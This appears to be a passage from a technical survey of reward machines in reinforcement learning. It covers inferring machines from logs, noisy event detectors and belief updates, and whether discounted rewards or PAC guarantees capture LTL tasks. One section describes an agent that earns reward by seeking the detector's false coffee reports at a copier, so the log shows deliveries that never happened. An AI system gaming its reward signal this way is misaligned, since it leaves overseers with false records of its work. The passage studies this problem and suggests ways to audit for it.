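The inference method must assume that noise never hides a real difference between two rewards. In the coffee example, rewards may differ from their expected value by up to 0.1. If deliveries from one coffee machine earned 0.02 more on average, and their rewards varied less, the noise could cover the difference completely. The inferred reward machine might then treat both kinds of delivery alike, and a reviewer wouldn't see the small bonus.

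### Machines that serve as memory

The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards can be useless if the agent sees only part of its environment. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a building where pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either the red or the blue room. The agent can see only the room it is in. A one-state machine predicts every reward, since eating a cookie always earns 1. But that machine can't help an agent that has just found the red room empty remember that the cookie must be in the blue one.

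A machine with four states can record whether there is no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, one in the red room, or one in the blue room. A one-state machine gives the same rewards, so matching rewards provides no reason to choose the four-state machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore search for the machine that best predicts which labels can come next. In three grid worlds, their agents clearly outperformed agents with recurrent networks, which made little progress even though they received the same labels. The learned machines led to near-optimal policies in two of the three grid worlds.

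The method misses facts that change only how likely an event is. In the paper's counterexample, a force pulls the agent downwards until it presses a button. Pressing the button makes the cookie much easier to reach, but the same labels are possible whether the force is on or off, so nothing in the search favours recording the force's state.

An evaluator has to read these machines differently because some transitions record a change in what the agent knows, others record progress on the task, and the machine doesn't mark which is which. A move from "either room" to "blue room" means that the agent has found out where the cookie is, while a move to "no cookie" means that it has just earned its reward.

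### What data can identify

Sometimes the log doesn't contain rewards. For this case, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine from the agent's choices alone. They assume that the agent is optimal for a standard objective that also rewards some randomness, and that the observer knows its action probabilities after every sequence of labels up to some length. If the agent acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, the two histories must lead to different machine states. A logic solver finds the smallest machine that meets all these constraints, and a further step finds rewards that explain the behaviour.

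The inferred machine is correct up to policy equivalence, which means that it leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true machine in that environment. This is guaranteed if the histories have at least |S| · u² labels, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. For a patrol task on a 16-cell grid with four machine states, this comes to 256 labels, but six labels were enough in practice. The solver found six solutions, and all were the true machine with its states renamed.

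Another example shows how little policy equivalence can guarantee. A robot has to stack blocks in arrangement *a* and then *b*, without passing through a forbidden arrangement *d*. Success earns 1 at every step from then on. Passing through *d* earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases the robot's later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. Its later behaviour therefore doesn't show whether it succeeded or failed, which is the distinction an evaluator most needs. With up to four machine states allowed, over 1,000 machines fitted the data. When the limit was three, the solver found a smaller machine that also fitted.

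*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the labels. Its method infers both the machine and the labelling function using only which cells the agent visited and how it chose its actions. In a 16-cell warehouse, the method correctly separated the pickup point, the drop-off point and a four-cell danger zone from the remaining cells. All 12 of its solutions were the true machine and labels under different names.

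The paper also presents a way to reduce the data required. The algorithm looks for pairs of histories that about half of the remaining candidate machines place in the same state and the rest place in different states, then checks how the agent behaves after each history. On the patrol task, this reduced the memory for storing constraints from about 25 GB to 0.15 GB and halved the running time. The method still requires a small, discrete environment and exact knowledge of an optimal agent's choices. The paper describes it as a foundation and not yet a practical tool.

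An algorithm that learns labels only up to renaming can find that four cells belong together, but it can't determine that they are dangerous. This limitation is minor for the algorithm but serious for a reader, because a person has to supply the meaning afterwards and may get it wrong.

### What an inferred machine is evidence of

An inferred machine is a hypothesis about what was rewarded. In the earlier example, the reward code never resets *has_coffee* after a delivery, so an algorithm given enough runs would correctly infer machine B. If an evaluator then checks the agent's log against B, every reward matches. This shows that B describes the reward code accurately, but the programmer wanted machine A. No number of matching runs can reveal that, because B was inferred from the faulty reward. The evaluator needs an independent statement of the task, such as a formula from somebody who knows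 what the office wants.

The machine can still be the quickest way to find the fault, which appears in B's diagram as a single rewarded loop. If the evaluator has a formula for the intended task, software can compare it with the machine and return a short trace on which they disagree, {c}, {o}, {o}. This could be especially useful if the reward comes from a neural network, although the network's outputs would probably require the methods for noisy rewards.

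The fault can be found only if it shows up in the data. If no logged run returns to the office after a delivery, A and B fit equally well and the algorithm may return A. The reviewer would then approve a machine that matches the intended task while the agent trains on a reward that doesn't. It is safer to generate several machines that fit, find runs on which they differ, and test those runs on the actual reward function. In the office example, one extra step through the door after a delivery would be enough to distinguish A from B.

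## What happens when events are detected wrongly?

A reward machine reads labels, so its state records the events that the labelling function reported, whether or not they happened. The checks on runs and policies described earlier all assume the labels are correct. An auditor who replays a log with a false coffee report gets the same machine states as the original software, including the same error about the coffee.

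Suppose the coffee detector has a 1% chance of falsely reporting coffee on each step without it. Over 200 such steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A single false report permanently corrupts the record, because it moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ and no transition leads back. If the agent then walks to the office without coffee, the machine enters its accepting state and gives a reward of 1.

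A false report of a broken decoration ends the run as a failure. If the detector misses the coffee, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent can try again. If it misses a broken decoration, the log records a failed run as a success.

A designer could make the machine wait for two coffee reports in a row. This would cut the 87% to about 2%, but only if errors on successive steps are independent. A camera that mistakes a shadow for a cup will probably do so again on the next frame.

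### Keeping a belief over machine states

Instead of committing to one machine state, the software can keep a state belief, which gives each machine state a probability. It first works out how likely it is that the reported event occurred. Suppose the agent is at a coffee machine on 2% of steps, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of coffee after a report is

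0.02 · 0.9 / (0.02 · 0.9 + 0.98 · 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27.

The report is more likely false than true, because steps without coffee are so common that false reports on 5% of them outnumber the real visits. If the detector reports nothing, the probability of coffee is about 0.2%.

The software then moves the probabilities along the machine's transitions:

new belief in u′ = the sum, over all machine states u and labels L with δᵤ(u, L) = u′, of (old belief in u) · P(L | report)

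An agent that was certainly in u₀ now has a belief of 0.73 in u₀ and 0.27 in u₁. If it goes straight to the office and the office detector is reliable, its belief in "delivered" becomes about 0.27.

The policy takes the belief as an input in place of the machine state, and the reward must also depend on the belief. Parac and colleagues set the reward to 1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward at each step is then the increase in the believed probability of the accepting state, minus the increase in the believed probability of the rejecting state. The doubtful delivery would therefore receive a reward of about 0.27.

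A belief over machine states records uncertainty that a single state omits, but it is harder to read. If a log entry says "27% has coffee", the reader must decide whether the agent has made progress. To recompute the belief, an auditor needs the detector's error rates and the assumed frequency of each event, as well as the trace and the machine.

### Errors that repeat

This update counts every report as a separate chance that the event occurred. Parac and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that stays on the coffee machine's cell for three steps. The first report puts the belief in "has coffee" at 65%, and two more identical reports raise it to 88% and then 96%, even though the agent has not moved.

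In the 27% example, a second report from the same cell would raise the belief to 47%, which is wrong however the detector errs. If its errors are independent from step to step, the probability of coffee after two reports should be 87%. If it always makes the same mistake in that cell, the probability should stay at 27%, because the second report adds no information.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this method independent belief updating (IBU) and compares it with two others. The naive method treats the detector's best guess as true and tracks a single machine state. Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) trains a model, such as a recurrent network, to predict the machine state from the whole history.

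They proved that when the agent sees only part of its environment, only TDM can always produce the correct belief. Their counterexample to IBU uses a hidden condition that holds with probability 0.5 and would move the machine from u₀ to u₁. After one uninformative observation, IBU splits its belief evenly between the two states. The next observation reveals that the condition never held, so the belief should return entirely to u₀. But the machine has no transition from u₁ to u₀, so IBU cannot move that half of its belief back.

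The experiments gave agents true rewards during training but only unreliable labels for tracking the machine state. In three of the four environments, the detectors were neural networks that first trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour. These are the behaviours that Li and colleagues observed:

| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig for gold and deliver it | Digs up worthless pyrite in a cell it rates 60% likely to hold gold, then leaves | Digs in the same cells again and again | Digs in several different cells |
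| Fetch a package past a traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Clean a kitchen, then leave the house | Enters and does the chores | Wanders about outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |

In the traffic task, the agent's camera faces forward, so an agent in reverse can't see the light. The chance that the light is red is below 50%, and the naive method rounds this down to "no violation". In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. IBU counts that chance again at every step, so after ten steps outside the kitchen, its belief that a given chore is done has reached 98%. The naive method succeeds here only because it rounds one in three down to "not done", which happens to send the agent into the kitchen.

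TDM learned about as fast and as well as an agent with perfect labels, while a recurrent policy that did not use the reward machine made little progress. In the fourth environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and all three methods worked. The detectors were least certain when the car was almost close enough to count as touching, and the agents learned to drive closer.

An evaluator who uses TDM needs training data with the true machine states, and a new model for every machine. TDM's belief is the output of a neural network, so an auditor can't rebuild it from the labels and the transition table.

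### Learning the machine from unreliable labels

False labels are a bigger problem when the reward machine is learned from data, because a machine that fits every run also fits the detector's mistakes. Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, samples ten possible traces from each run according to the label probabilities. It then searches for a machine by trading off the machine's size against the total weight of the examples the machine gets wrong, so the search can ignore rare traces that are probably noise. Prob-IRM relearns the machine when the final beliefs about the machine's state disagree too much with how the runs ended. The method requires the agent to know for certain whether each run succeeded, failed or was incomplete.

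The experiments covered three office tasks and three tasks that involved touching coloured balls in a given order. In most of them, only the detector for the first required event was noisy, and at the highest noise level 80% of its reports were correct. This noise is milder than it sounds, because with two coffee machines on 108 cells, a detector has to be right on about 99.5% of steps for 80% of its coffee reports to be correct.

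Prob-IRM eventually did about as well as agents with a handwritten machine, except on the A-to-D patrol at the highest noise level, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. ISA, which treats every label as correct, solved the office tasks without noise but did much worse with it. Longer tasks were harder for Prob-IRM. At the 80% level, it learned to visit up to three locations in order, but its performance declined at four and it mostly failed at five, because traces without an error became too rare to learn from.

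When all three detectors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. In the handwritten machine, small probabilities of false coffee and office reports add up over a run until the software wrongly ends the episode. They add up more slowly in the learned machine. But a reviewer who reads such a machine as a statement of the task may be misled, because part of its structure compensates for detector errors.

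### A language model as author and a vision model as detector

Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a detector on pictures of the traffic task, without training it for the task, and found it nearly as good as a purpose-built network. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose model, Gemma-4-31B, to write the propositions and the reward machine from a plain-language task, and to label images by answering questions such as "Is the drawer open?"

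The model wrote machines for 12 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Given an expert's propositions and a prompt to split the task into parts, it produced a machine equivalent to the expert's in all 120 attempts. When it also had to invent the propositions, it succeeded in 114. The other six machines were malformed in ways that software can detect, such as two transitions matching the same label. When prompted for the whole machine at once, the model did much worse, failing all 30 attempts at three robot tasks. These figures measure only how well the model writes machines, because the policies trained with expert-written machines and propositions.

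The labels were much less even. The table covers a coloured grid, a 3D room with objects to pick up, and a robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube:

| Event | Share of frames where true | Frames labelled correctly | Reports that were true | True cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, all events | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| 3D room, all pickups | 1.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Robot, cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
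| Robot, drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Robot, window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

The window labels were worse than useless by one measure, since answering "no" every time would have been right on 63.9% of frames.

RM-VLM compensates for detection errors by using knowledge of what can happen in the environment when it updates its belief. Every object in the grid has a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape is suspect. In the paper's example, with true- and false-positive rates of 90% and 5%, that report leaves 94% of the belief on "red object not yet reached". A report of "red" and "circle" together moves 84% of the belief to the accepting state. The reward machines for the robot tasks have extra states for the locks, which the model detects well, so a false "drawer open" has little effect while the drawer is locked.

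These are the success rates on the four robot tasks. All the agents learned from a fixed set of recorded runs:

| Task | Naive | IBU | RM-VLM's belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

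An ordinary belief did no better than the naive method, so the gains came from the added knowledge. Only on the closing task were results still well below those with true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% on that task with the same labels, so the labels were not the only cause of the shortfall. Splitting a task into events also helped, since agents put the cube in the drawer only 2% of the time when the vision model instead judged whether the whole task was complete.

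In the grid, where labels were nearly perfect, Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped some at random. On the task of visiting six objects under ordering rules, with a 2% chance of flipping each label, naive tracking ended up in a wrong machine state in 46% of episodes. The naive agent succeeded in 55% of episodes, IBU in 0% and RM-VLM in 79%. At a 5% flip rate, RM-VLM's success rate fell to 52%.

The belief update needs the detector's error rates, which the researchers estimated by comparing its labels with the true ones on some of the recorded runs. At the 5% flip rate, assuming half the true rate did no harm, but assuming double it made the belief so uncertain that the agent never succeeded.

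### Learned labels, or no labels

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network detector to recognise each proposition from a fixed set of labelled runs. The agent can then train on any reward machine built from those propositions, using only rewards computed from the network's labels. In the coloured grid, 5,000 random runs were enough for the agent to get a perfect true score on visiting three triangles in order. In a robot environment, with 350 runs steered by hand, the agent averaged 0.61 out of 1 on finding a green box and lifting it.

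The machine is as readable as before, but the meaning of its propositions is less certain. "Red" on a transition now means whatever makes the network output "red", and the method tracks a single machine state as if the network were always right. An evaluator can at least test how well the network detects each proposition on labelled images, which is easier than testing a network that scores the whole task.

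*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function. Each transition instead has a guard, an arithmetic condition on the raw environment state. For a coffee machine at (3, 6), the guard could be "x = 3 and y = 6", or "3 ≤ x < 4 and 6 ≤ y < 7" if positions are continuous. Guards that lead from one machine state to different states must never hold at the same time, and some guard must hold for every input. A logic solver can check both requirements. Krug and Neider report that agents with these machines did as well as agents with ordinary reward machines.

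With guards, an auditor can recompute each transition from the logged states, because there is no hidden detector code. But the guards show only coordinates, so the reader has to know what is at each location. If somebody moves the coffee machine, the guard becomes wrong even though its text hasn't changed. Guards also suit only states made up of a few meaningful, accurate numbers. Each RM-VLM image contains 338,688 colour values, and nobody could read a guard written over that many.

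### Errors that the agent is rewarded for finding

An agent rewarded according to the detector's reports can get more reward by seeking out false ones, because learning reinforces any behavior that was rewarded, even if the report was wrong. The calculations so far assume instead that errors don't depend on what the agent does.

Suppose the detector mistakes the office copier for a coffee machine and makes no other false reports. The copier occupies one of 108 cells, so the false-positive rate is about 1% when the agent moves at random. A real delivery takes 12 moves and has a discounted return of 0.31, while a trip past the copier takes 4 moves and has a return of 0.73. The policy that maximizes the reported reward therefore goes to the copier every time, so all its coffee reports are false, but the log shows only successful deliveries.

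A belief gives limited protection against detection errors. With the same 2% frequency of coffee and 90% true-positive rate, one report at the copier puts the belief in "has coffee" at 65%. Under IBU, two more steps there raise it to 96%. If the reward follows the belief, waiting raises the discounted return from 0.47 to 0.56. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that the belief in their method can build up falsely in this way. They found little practical effect, but in most of their tests the errors came from simulated sensors with fixed error rates, so no particular cell would have consistently caused false detections.

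Training also changes how often real events occur. In the four-move delivery, the agent occupies five positions, one of which is at the coffee machine. At that frequency, a report from the detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate is 82% likely to be true, not 27%. A belief computed from rates and frequencies measured on old trajectories can therefore give the detector's reports too little weight as well as too much.

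The clearest case of exploitation comes from a baseline in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. Li and colleagues trained a network on the same recorded runs to predict the reward for whole tasks, without events or a machine. In the robot environment, the resulting policy earned a high predicted return but almost no true reward. The agents trained on event labels did not have this problem in the coloured grid, where they got a perfect true score on two of the four tasks and 0.94 out of 1 on a third. This suggests that separate event detectors can be harder to exploit than a single reward model, but the comparison involves only two environments.

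The other experiments say less about exploitation:

- The naive agent that reversed through red lights was training on true rewards, so it wasn't earning anything for false labels. Li and colleagues also kept retraining the detector on the policy's own runs in that task, so outdated error rates don't explain the behaviour.
- Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained agents against a frozen detector in a live environment only in the coloured grid, where that detector was almost perfect and left few errors to find. Their robot agents learned from recorded runs and couldn't try new ways to trigger the detector.
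- In one Prob-IRM test, simple classifiers learned to detect events from 1,000 random episodes before the policy trained against them. Agents ended up with worse policies than usual, even with a handwritten machine. Parac and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the noise and don't separate ordinary errors from errors the policy sought out.

None of these four papers appears to remeasure a detector's error rates on runs of the policy trained against it, which would be the direct test. An evaluator can do this by having a person check a random sample of the trained policy's reported deliveries against video. If all 299 deliveries in a sample are real, the share of false ones is below 1% with 95% confidence. Broken decorations that the detector missed won't be in the log, so the person also has to watch some runs in which the log shows nothing wrong.

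## Does maximising the reward maximise the chance of satisfying the formula?

Even if every label is correct, the policy that earns the most reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose the agent has its coffee and stands beside the office on a slippery floor. If it steps straight in, it delivers the coffee with probability 0.9 and otherwise slides into a decoration. It can also take a dry detour, which never fails and reaches the office on the 20th move. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 for delivery, so delivering on move t adds γ^(t−1) to the return.

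| | Direct step | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Expected return, γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Expected return, γ = 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Satisfaction probability | 0.90 | 1 |

The coffee formula sets no deadline, so the detour always gives a better chance of satisfying it. With γ = 0.99, however, the policy that maximises the reward takes the direct step and breaks a decoration in one run out of ten. CRM is still proven to converge to an optimal policy, which in this case is the risky one.

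The detour earns more only if γ is above about 0.9945. This threshold depends on the building, and rises to about 0.9995 if the detour takes 200 moves or if the direct step succeeds 99% of the time. Somebody has to choose γ before training, when the length of the detour and the success rate of the direct step may both be unknown.

If people in the office would rather risk breaking a decoration than wait longer for their coffee, the discounted reward describes what they want better than the formula does. But the reward and the formula are different specifications, so a proof about one doesn't apply to the other.

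### No discount factor is safe everywhere

Suppose the agent can wait at a side door instead of taking the detour. The door opens with probability p on each move and lets the agent straight into the office. It is certain to open eventually, so waiting satisfies the formula with probability 1. The expected return from waiting is

p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.995, this is 0.96 for p = 0.1 but only 0.67 for p = 0.01, which is less than the direct step earns. Raising γ helps with this door, but for any γ below 1, a slower door reverses the choice again.

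Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no translation from "eventually reach the goal" to a discounted reward machine preserves optimality. A translation preserves optimality if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. The result holds even for rewards that depend on the whole history.

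Their argument applies to the side door. If the door never opened, the direct step would be the only way in, so it would have to earn more than waiting by some margin. Discounting makes the total reward after some step t too small to make up that margin. Now suppose the door almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps but opens eventually. Waiting then earns almost the same as if the door never opened. If the direct step is even slightly risky, waiting is more likely to satisfy the formula, but the direct step still earns more. The same argument applies to safety formulas such as "never break a decoration".

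Practical methods therefore make the discount factor adjustable, with a proof that the agent learns the right task once the factor is close enough to 1. A 2020 method by Bozkurt and colleagues, described by Alur and colleagues, uses two discount factors. When the automaton is in an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ₁ and discounts later rewards by γ₁. In all other states, it earns nothing and discounts later rewards by γ₂, which is closer to 1.

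Take the task "visit the mail room again and again". An agent that stays in the mail room forever earns exactly 1, so a plan with a 90% chance of getting in and staying there is worth 0.9. A safe patrol that visits the mail room every 100 steps is worth, counting from a visit,

(1 − γ₁) / (1 − γ₁ · γ₂⁹⁹).

With γ₁ = 0.99, the patrol is worth 0.51 if γ₂ = 0.9999 and 0.91 if γ₂ = 0.99999. Only the second setting makes the agent choose the patrol, which is certain to satisfy the formula. A longer patrol would need γ₂ even closer to 1. Alur and colleagues point out that the safe discount values depend on the unknown transition probabilities. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* likewise notes that such methods choose the discount by making assumptions about the environment.

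### Rewarding the long-run average

An alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run, which gives early rewards no advantage. For the coffee task, the machine can give a reward of 0 at every step until the delivery and 1 at every step after it. A run with a delivery then has a long-run average of 1, however long the delivery took, and a run without one averages 0, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. For "never break a decoration", the machine gives 1 at every step until a decoration breaks and 0 from then on. Alur and colleagues proved that these translations preserve optimality in every environment.

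Repeated tasks are harder. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit to the mail room, the safe patrol averages 0.01 per step and the risky plan averages 0.9. Also rewarding the 50 steps after each visit would raise the patrol's average to only about 0.5. A machine with more states could cover longer gaps between visits, but every machine has finitely many states, and an agent can leave gaps longer than the machine covers. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only labels can preserve optimality for this task in all environments.

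*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* presents a way around this limit. It starts with a task in which a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. Suppose the reward depends only on the current move, and staying on the road earns r.

| What the car does | Satisfies the task? | Average, memoryless reward | Average, reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never visits the station | no | r | 0 |
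| Visits once, then stays on the road | yes | r | 1 |
| Visits twice, then stays on the road | no | r | 0 |

The trip to the station takes only two moves, so no reward for it can change the average reward of an infinite run. A car that never refuels therefore earns as much as one that does the task correctly, whatever reward values the programmer chooses. A reward machine solves the problem with three states, which record whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one. It gives a reward of 1 at every step in the one-visit state.

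The paper extends this to every LTL formula. For example, an agent that must keep visiting the mail room can either walk back and forth or stand in the corridor. The corridor and the mail room are both in an accepting end component. If the machine rewarded every step in that component, an agent could earn the maximum reward by standing in the corridor forever, without ever collecting mail. The translation therefore picks one action for each state in part of the component, so that an agent following these actions keeps visiting the mail room. The machine gives rewards only while the agent follows them.

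An agent that later goes to the mail room by some other route can satisfy the formula and still get an average reward of 0. A policy's expected average reward can therefore be lower than its satisfaction probability, but the paper proves that it is never higher. The paper also proves that the best achievable values of the two are equal, so a policy whose expected average reward is within 0.05 of the best also has a satisfaction probability within 0.05 of the best.

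If the programmer knows which transitions are possible, even if not their probabilities, this machine needs only one more state than the formula's automaton. Otherwise it also has to record every transition of the product MDP that the agent has seen, because a new transition can reveal a new loop or show that an apparent loop has an exit. The petrol-station task has two places, two actions and a three-state automaton, which allows up to 24 such transitions, so the record could be any of up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) sets of transitions.

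This construction doesn't contradict the result about label-reading machines, because it reads the environment's full states and actions. That also makes the machine a poor progress record. An auditor needs a complete log of states and actions to replay it, most of its state is a list of what the agent has explored, and it fits only one environment. It seems better to train with the large machine and keep the formula's small automaton as the record for people to read.

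### What finite experience can guarantee

Even when the reward agrees with the formula, the agent still has to find the best policy. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that if the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities, a PAC guarantee is possible only for formulas that can be decided within a fixed horizon. This excludes "eventually", "always" and "again and again".

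Their example uses two environments, such as two office buildings, each with a locked office door and two buttons beside it. On each press, one button opens the door with probability p, and the other permanently jams it with probability p. Otherwise a press does nothing. The buttons swap functions between the buildings, and the agent doesn't know which building it is in. It reaches the office with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the button that opens the door, and with probability 0 if it keeps pressing the other.

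The learner can tell the buttons apart only after one of them has worked. The chance that one works within N presses is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If none works, the learner has to guess, and its guess will be right at most half the time in at least one of the buildings. A learner that has to be right with probability 1 − δ therefore needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p) presses.

| Chance that a press works | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 presses | Presses needed for 95% confidence, at least |
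|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 230 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 2,302 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 23,025 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 2.3 million |

The last column grows without limit as p shrinks, so no number of presses is enough for every building. Yang and colleagues showed how to build a similar pair of environments for any formula without a fixed horizon. Every such formula has a run that repeats a loop forever, where leaving the loop after any number of rounds could reverse the result. Each round of the loop corresponds to a press with no effect, and the exit corresponds to a press that works.

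The theorem rules out a guarantee made in advance for every environment. Learning can still succeed in a particular one, and many agents in earlier experiments learned such tasks well. But when Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on the two-environment example and lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety formulas have no PAC guarantee. Suppose the agent must never break a decoration and can wait in either of two corridors. In one, a draught has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of knocking over a decoration and breaking it. Waiting there forever is certain to violate the formula, while waiting in the other corridor never does. After 1,000 steps in each, there is a 99.9% chance that the agent has seen no difference between them.

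Satisfaction probability is as sensitive to small errors about the environment as to small changes in a policy, but discounted return barely changes with them. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for the breakage, the draughty corridor lowers the agent's return by only about 0.0001.

This is also why discounted rewards can be learned. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved that the discounted return of a simple reward machine has a PAC guarantee. If rewards are at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, everything after step 917 changes the return by at most 0.01, so the learner can ignore it. They proved the same for methods such as Bozkurt's, as long as the two discount factors stay fixed.

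A PAC guarantee for a reward machine therefore applies to the return. In the building where buttons work once in a million presses, pressing the right button has an expected return of about 0.0001 with γ = 0.99. A policy that presses the wrong button forever never delivers the coffee, but its return is within 0.0001 of optimal, so it meets almost any PAC requirement.

### Buying a guarantee

The simplest way to get a guarantee for the formula itself is to add a deadline. "Reach the office within 50 moves" has a fixed horizon, so it is PAC-learnable. Very rare events stop mattering. A button that works once in a million presses opens the door within 50 moves only 0.005% of the time, so a policy that never presses it does almost as well. However, a delivery on move 51 counts as a failure. Deadlines also make formulas long, because plain LTL needs a separate term for each step.

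Another option is to change what the temporal operators mean, as in the 2017 variant of LTL whose operators can expire. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that this variant is PAC-learnable. But if "eventually reach the office" has a 1% chance of expiring after each move, the 20-move detour succeeds with probability 0.83 and the direct step with 0.9. The original conflict returns, but it is now written into the specification, where a reader can find it.

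A learner can keep ordinary LTL if it has more information about the environment. Perez and colleagues give a PAC algorithm that needs the recurrence time, which is how long a run must be to reveal long-term behaviour. The algorithm builds a model of the environment in which every unfamiliar action leads to success until the learner has sampled it often enough. The best policy in this model therefore keeps trying unfamiliar actions. The algorithm stops when the policy can reach only familiar actions within the recurrence time.

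Perez and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small grid where the agent has to visit two cells repeatedly without falling into a trap. The product MDP had 12 states and four actions, and the recurrence time was 19 steps. To guarantee with 90% confidence that the policy's satisfaction probability is within 0.3 of the best possible, the theorem requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair. The program finished in about 40 minutes, and its policy was optimal in every run they observed. They suspect that far fewer samples would be enough.

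The recurrence time is usually unknown too. On this grid its true value is 19 steps, but the upper bound based on the smallest transition probability, 0.2, is about 22 billion. A guarantee based on that bound would be valid but useless, because the number of samples grows with the square of the bound. If the assumed smallest probability is too high, the guarantee doesn't hold.

In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025) proved a different kind of guarantee, a bound on regret. Each episode's shortfall is the highest achievable satisfaction probability minus that of the policy in use, and regret is the total shortfall over all training episodes. With high probability, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. After 100 times as many episodes, the total is about 10 times as large, so the average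 shortfall is about a tenth of what it was.

The algorithm also needs a lower bound on the smallest transition probability to work out which transitions are possible. It then treats satisfying the formula as reaching good end components and avoiding bad ones. In each episode it follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable environment consistent with its data. The agent must be able to return to the start if it gets stuck, which is easy in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot.

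In a gridworld test, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than Perez and colleagues' algorithm. The worst-case guarantee is much weaker. For five states, two actions and a smallest probability of 0.1, the regret bound becomes useful only after more than 100 trillion episodes, if episodes last as long as the theory allows.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee that any particular policy is good. Suppose a learner uses the best policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it uses one that always fails. In a million episodes it uses the failing policy only 1,000 times, so its average shortfall is at most 0.001. But it keeps using that policy indefinitely, and an evaluator who receives the policy from episode 1,000,000 gets the failing one.

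Yang and colleagues also point to a 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that runs for a set time and then reports how far its policy might be from optimal, rather than guaranteeing a given accuracy in advance. The reported gap can be 1, the largest possible, but the evaluator then at least knows that the run produced no useful guarantee.

### Learning the best policy eventually

Without knowledge of the probabilities, a learner can still be certain to reach an optimal policy at some unknown time. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proved this by combining its translation with a series of ordinary discounted problems. In round k, the learner uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and looks for a policy within 1/k of optimal, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These bounds add up to about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The discount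 factor eventually passes whatever threshold the environment requires. In round 181 of the slippery-floor example, it becomes high enough to favour the detour.

The learner has no way to detect when it has reached that round. The policy from round 100 would still take the risky step, and nothing in the first 100 rounds would show that a later round would change the policy.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, get a similar result without rewards. Their algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability and halves the guess at each stage, along with the permitted error and the failure probability. If the true value is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards, when it is 1/1,024. Once the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within that error of optimal must be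 optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage on. The method covers tasks where the agent must reach a goal, and known constructions reduce other LTL tasks to these.

The 2024 theorem states that the policies' values converge and that every policy is optimal from some round on. Palasamudram and colleagues say it shows only that the values converge, and they describe the new result as stronger. The clearer advance is that the new threshold depends on properties of the environment instead of on discount factors, and that the method now has a working implementation.

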